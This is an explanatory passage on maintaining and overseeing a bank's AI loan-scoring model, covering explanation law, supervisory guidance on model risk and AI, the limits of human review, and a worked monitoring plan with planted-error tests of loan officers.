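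A counterfactual such as "with no missed payment, the score would be 0.40" fits that ruling well. The explanation that cited debt when the model had relied on the postcode would not satisfy it, because it did not describe what the bank did. But neither the ruling nor Article 86 expressly requires the bank to write to the applicant again when a later model makes the bank's earlier advice obsolete.

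A decision can fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a human reviews it. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has a similar effect, because it treats a decision as solely automated unless a human was meaningfully involved. A bank whose officers accept every refusal the model recommends would struggle to show under either law that its decisions weren't automated.

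### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit for much longer. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to tell refused applicants the specific main reasons, or that they can ask for them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The duty applies whether a person, a model or both made the decision.

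The official commentary on Regulation B suggests that giving an applicant more than four reasons for an adverse decision is unlikely to help. To choose reasons from a scorecard, a lender can find the features on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if they give similar results.

The choice of reference affects what the letter says, as it affects a SHAP chart. The approved applicants closest to the loan model's threshold have high debt and no missed payment, so a letter that compared the woman with them would mention only her missed payment. If the reference had low debt, the letter would mention both her debt and the missed payment. Regulators wrote the commentary with scorecards in mind, so applying it to SHAP is an inference, but a bank should at least choose one reference, record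 it and use it for every letter.

An accurate reason can still be useless to the person who receives it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has criticised firms for giving consumers technical explanations they can't understand and for assuming that AI-generated text is clear without testing it, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). The bank could test its letters by asking a few dozen people what they would do after receiving one.

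### Supervisory guidance and voluntary standards

Supervisors' guidance deals more directly with maintenance. In April 2026, three American agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on *model risk*, the losses a bank can suffer from decisions that rely on a model. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* calls the change the most significant shift in this area for fifteen years. The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year, while the new guidance lets the frequency depend on the model.

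The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve ties the amount of checking to a model's *materiality*, which combines its purpose with how much business depends on it. For an immaterial model, a bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for its use becoming more important. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act on unsafe practices or violations of law. This gives banks more freedom but makes it harder for validators to justify requests for time and money.

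The agencies also withdrew older documents, including 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). In the same notice, the OCC said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including the generative and agentic systems that the new guidance leaves out.

In Canada, by contrast, Guideline E-23 from the federal financial supervisor will cover AI and machine learning models at all federally regulated institutions from 1 May 2027. It applies to every stage of a model's life, from design and data through review, deployment and monitoring to decommissioning, and calls for more work on riskier models. In July, Friesen (2026) wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to show how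 their AI makes decisions.

Two voluntary standards also apply outside banking. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides AI risk management into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. It includes monitoring after deployment, ways for users to appeal or override outputs, and safe retirement of systems. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation, and independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets it. A certificate is evidence that the bank has policies, responsibilities and regular reviews, but not that the loan model is accurate or that the officers catch its mistakes.

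In October 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, published twelve non-binding practices for financial firms worldwide. They cover the whole life of an AI system. Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), which analyses the June draft, predicts that the practices will influence supervisors and recommends fitting AI into existing risk management instead of building a separate structure.

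### Whether human review is a safeguard

Some of the same regulators doubt how much protection human review gives. In this arrangement, usually called *human in the loop*, a person checks or approves an AI system's outputs. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB considered retaining overall accountability more important than human review.

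Agents are one reason for doubt. In its June draft, the FSB called them "a distinct challenge for human oversight", according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). An agent could depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to intervene in time. Firms at Bank of England meetings in late 2025 also thought that agents challenged the whole idea of a human in the loop, according to the Bank's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026). Several wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. These firms would benefit from lighter checks before deployment, so their views are not neutral, but a person can't approve thousands of tool calls one at a time.

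Human review can also reassure people without protecting them. In the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast *The Human Interface*, the researcher Johann Laux cites studies in which people trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. If the reviewer is ineffective, this trust is misplaced. Laux also describes Madeleine Elish's idea of a *moral crumple zone*, in which a frontline worker takes the blame for a fault in the system, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A loan officer with six minutes per file could easily be blamed in this way.

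Those are good reasons not to rely on the officer alone, but making a senior manager accountable for the model's results can't replace him. The manager won't see the mistakes in single files that an officer can find. The officer can also hear an applicant's objections and correct one decision without waiting for a new model. If the bank removed him, more of its refusals would become solely automated decisions under the GDPR.

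The FSB's final report called for stronger human oversight of agents, especially in higher-risk uses. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek news report, reports that the intensity of oversight should depend on the importance, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. Firms should define in advance what triggers human approval. Where practical, they should choose more explainable systems or consider compensating controls. The June draft gave financial transactions above a set amount as an example of an action needing approval.

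The FSB also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version warns that agents don't reason like humans and that new tools or prompts can change their behaviour, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The maintenance plan should therefore require a check when an agent gets a new tool, even if the underlying model is the same.

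A law firm argues in Mondaq's *Cultures Reshaped By Automation* that merely having a human present won't fix a poorly designed system, but that human judgement contributes to most of the other safeguards, such as alerts, performance monitoring and emergency stops. That view seems about right, so a bank should treat review as a control with a measurable failure rate. If it doesn't know that rate, it has no basis for counting the reviewing officer as a safeguard.

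### What firms do after deployment

Financial firms seem to put more effort into approving AI than into monitoring and reviewing it afterwards. A Bank of England and FCA survey of 196 British firms, published in October 2026, found that 86% used AI. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that human approval, reviews before deployment and checks on vendors were common. Ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less common, although 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies or standards.

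Firms also know less about the systems they buy. While 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for systems they developed themselves, only 24% did for third-party systems. More than half of the systems that firms considered highly material came from third parties. For these systems, 81% of respondents relied on vendors' assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Even if a contract requires the vendor to announce changes, the bank can't tell from it whether an update has made the system's explanations wrong.

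The detailed figures describe the 105 firms that completed the full survey rather than the whole sector, and the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of the reported systems. Firms also reported on themselves, which may make their controls look better than they are. If a firm reports "human approval", somebody approves the outputs, but that person may not notice mistakes.

National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA found some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to escalate problems. Adding these arrangements later left gaps in accountability. The FCA's examples of good practice include continuous monitoring, trained oversight staff and human oversight that is more than "a box-ticking exercise".

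### A plan for the loan model

The credit manager owns the maintenance plan because she answers for the lending results and can pay for the work. The validator carries out the checks and reports to someone other than her, so she can't quietly drop a test that might stop her own model. Each has a named deputy.

The model's inventory entry lists its version, purpose, known limits, vendor contracts, and last and next checks. It also lists every component that can change separately, including the explanation library, reference applicant and officer's screen. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar proposal to manage generative AI systems as a whole as well as part by part, because firms can update the parts independently.

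**Measures, thresholds and schedule.** The numbers in the table are examples, and the bank should set its own thresholds based on how much each measure normally varies. If the share of refusals has stayed between 19% and 21% for two years, a month at 24% deserves investigation, but it would mean little at a bank where the share moves by five points every month.

| Part | Measure | Threshold for action | Schedule |
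|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Share of refusals, for all applicants and by group | More than 3 points from the usual range | Monthly |
| Model | Predicted defaults compared with actual defaults, by group | A gap of more than 3 points | Quarterly, as loans mature |
| Explanations | Change in score after replacing the top features in 500 files, compared with random features | Less than three times the effect of random features | Quarterly and before each update |
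| Explanations | 50 stored charts, recalculated from their records | Any difference that the method's known sampling error can't explain | Quarterly |
| Explanations | Past counterfactuals, re-scored with the new model | More than 5% no longer lead to approval | Before each update |
| Interface | 20 test questions with known answers | Any wrong answer, applicant or model version | Weekly, by software |
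| Reviewers | Planted errors caught, and sound refusals overturned | Fewer than 40 of 60 errors caught, or more than 10 of 60 sound refusals overturned | Quarterly |
| Reviewers | Cases per officer and minutes per case | More cases than the agreed daily limit | Weekly |

One of the interface's test questions should be the officer's follow-up about low debt, to which the correct answer is 0.55 and not 0.20.

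**Events that trigger a check.** A calendar can't anticipate everything, so the validator also repeats the relevant checks when:

- a developer retrains the model, or a vendor announces or appears to have made a change
- someone changes the explanation library, the reference applicant or the officer's screen
- the bank starts lending to a new kind of customer
- unemployment jumps, or an industry practice changes, such as how banks move direct debits
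- officers overturn three refusals for the same reason
- an applicant wins a complaint about a refusal
- more than a quarter of the officers are new

When a check fails, the bank's response should depend on which part failed. If a chart is wrong but the score is right, the bank can remove the chart and leave officers with the what-if editor. If a retrained model fails, the bank can go back to the previous version, as long as that version still passes its own checks. If no version passes, officers assess applications without a score until the developers have repaired one. The validator needs authority to order any of these steps, because a plan that lets her only recommend a stop could leave a faulty model running for weeks while managers discuss the lost business. The bank also sets a repair date for each failure, and the validator repeats the failed test before the part returns to use.

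**Outdated explanations.** Before switching from model 3.2 to 3.3, the bank re-scores the advice in its past year's refusal letters. If it refuses 120,000 applications a year and scores 10,000 files a second, this takes about 12 seconds, though writing to people takes longer. If 5% of the advice no longer works, 6,000 applicants need a new letter or a promise that the bank will honour the old one for a fixed period. Checking before the update lets the manager cancel it if a small gain in accuracy doesn't justify breaking the bank's word to those applicants.

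**Training and workload.** New officers first practise on old cases with known outcomes, and see after each one whether they were right. They learn what the SHAP chart leaves out and when to check a fact outside the system. Every update comes with a one-page note on what the validator found, for example that debt now matters more for applicants without missed payments. The plan also caps the number of files per day, because officers would otherwise absorb extra work by spending less time on each file. If officers reach the cap, the manager has to add staff, delay decisions or reduce the number of cases that need review, and record which she chose.

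The manager sets aside staff hours for each check at the start of the year. If the money for checks comes from the budget for building the next model, building is likely to take priority.

The bank retires the model when it repeatedly fails, when its supplier stops supporting it, or when a simpler model works as well. It then disconnects the model from every other system that uses its scores, which is only possible if the inventory lists them. For as long as applicants can complain, the bank also keeps a working copy of the model with its data, explanation software and records, so that it can still reproduce the reasons for a refusal made in the model's last week.

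### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Most organisations could describe how they instruct their reviewers, but fewer know whether the instructions work. Laux gives the example of a company that hands its reviewer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then records the training as done. The company would have to test her afterwards to learn whether she can do the job. Laux acknowledges that such tests are slower and more expensive than a checklist.

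A *planted-error test* puts cases with known mistakes into the reviewers' normal work. Suppose the bank has six officers, who each review 80 refusals a day. The test has five steps:

1. The validator copies 120 old files, changes the names and other identifying details, and confirms the right decision for each.
2. She puts an error into 60 of them. In 30, the file contains a false fact, such as a missed payment that the bank statement disproves. In the other 30, the model or its explanation is at fault, for example because the chart belongs to another applicant.
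3. She leaves the other 60 as sound refusals, because an officer who overturned everything would catch every error.
4. The software mixes the files into the officers' queues over three months and blocks any letter or payment that would result.
5. She counts how many errors the officers caught and how many sound refusals they overturned.

Each officer sees ten planted errors among roughly 5,000 files. These errors are too rare to make officers unusually alert, which is an advantage over experiments in which the model is wrong a quarter of the time. The bank should tell officers that it runs such tests, but not which files are part of them.

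Suppose the officers catch 45 of the 60 errors, or 75%. This is an estimate of how often they would catch errors of this kind, and the usual way to calculate its 95% range is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad \hat p = 0.75,\ n = 60,\ z = 1.96$$

The result is about 63% to 84%. If the officers catch only 40 of 60 in the next test, their catch rate will appear to have dropped by eight points. But the 95% range for the change runs from a fall of about 25 points to a rise of about 8, so the manager can't tell whether the officers have become worse.

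The table shows how many planted errors each of two tests would need for an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 75%, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Real fall in the catch rate | Errors needed in each test |
|---|---|
| From 75% to 55% | About 90 |
| From 75% to 65% | About 330 |
| From 75% to 70% | About 1,250 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if every review were independent. Six officers who share habits and training provide less information than six who don't.

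The plan's threshold of 40 has the same weakness. If the true rate stayed at 75%, chance would set off an alarm in about one test in 20. If the true rate fell to 65%, the test would raise an alarm only slightly more than half the time. The validator can get a better estimate by combining the quarters. With 180 of 240 errors caught over a year, the range narrows to between 69% and 80%. However, if a decline began in the autumn, the better months before it would partly hide it.

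The total can also hide a serious weakness. The officers might have caught 28 of the 30 false facts but only 17 of the 30 faults in the model or its explanation (57%, with a range from 39% to 73%). They would then need practice in spotting wrong explanations, or a screen that makes them easier to notice. More general training would be a poor response because the officers already check facts well.

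Results for one person are too uncertain to justify punishment. An officer who catches seven of the ten errors in his cases could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. If the bank disciplined people on such evidence, it would often punish officers for bad luck, and they would start overturning sound refusals to protect themselves.

The bank can also use the same files to test whether the explanations help. If the software hides the SHAP chart in a random half of the planted cases, the bank can compare catch rates with and without it. With 240 errors a year, it could estimate the difference to within about 11 percentage points either way. The test would miss a small benefit, but it would provide evidence from the bank's own staff in their ordinary work, which the published experiments don't.

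The officers may still do better or worse on real mistakes than on planted ones. A validator can plant only errors she has thought of, so she may leave out the most damaging fault. She should therefore add new kinds of error from complaints and past failures, and keep some old ones so that she can compare results over time.

### Full and lighter plans

A full plan makes sense for the loan model but would be excessive for many other systems. Suppose the bank also uses a model to sort the 2,000 requests its staff send to the IT help desk each year. A wrongly sorted request wastes a few minutes. The hours below are assumptions for this imaginary bank.

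| Yearly work | Loan model, full plan | Help-desk model, lighter plan |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the model and interface | 224 hours | 12 hours |
| Testing explanations | 96 hours | None |
| Planted-error tests | 288 hours | None |
| Training | 96 hours | 2 hours |
| Validation | 200 hours | 6 hours |
| Correcting old explanations | 96 hours | None |
| Total | 1,000 hours | 20 hours |

At £50 an hour, the full plan costs £50,000, which is about 42p and 30 seconds of work for each of the 120,000 refusals. Using the full plan for the help desk would take half an hour per request, far longer than sorting the request by hand. The lighter plan needs only an owner, an inventory entry, a small sample of cases each quarter and an easy way for staff to report mistakes.

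The largest cost is the officers' review time. If they spent ten minutes on each refusal instead of six, the bank would need another 8,000 hours a year, costing £400,000. If 5% of its refusals are mistakes and the extra time raised the catch rate by ten percentage points, the officers would correct 600 more mistakes a year, at about £670 each. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the profit from those loans and how much weight the bank gives to the harm of a wrong refusal.

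The bank could spend less by giving extra time only to refusals that would become approvals if one doubtful fact were wrong. The what-if software can find these automatically. If they make up a quarter of refusals but contain half of the additional mistakes that officers could catch, the total cost falls to £100,000 and the cost per correction to about £330. The bank can test this guess before paying for the extra time by giving some officers ten minutes for planted cases of this type.

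Regulators generally accept lighter plans for less important uses. Under the FCA's guidance, firms judge what is proportionate, and Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) suggests that a system with little autonomy and extensive human involvement may count as relatively low risk. But human involvement reduces the risk only if the people catch mistakes, so the bank shouldn't use an untested reviewer to justify skipping the tests.

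The organisation also needs to notice when a minor system is put to a more serious use. If managers began using the help-desk model's records to judge which employees ask for too much support, the model's mistakes could affect someone's career, even though the model had not changed. The inventory entry should therefore state what the model is for, and the validator should review the model again before anyone relies on it for a new purpose.
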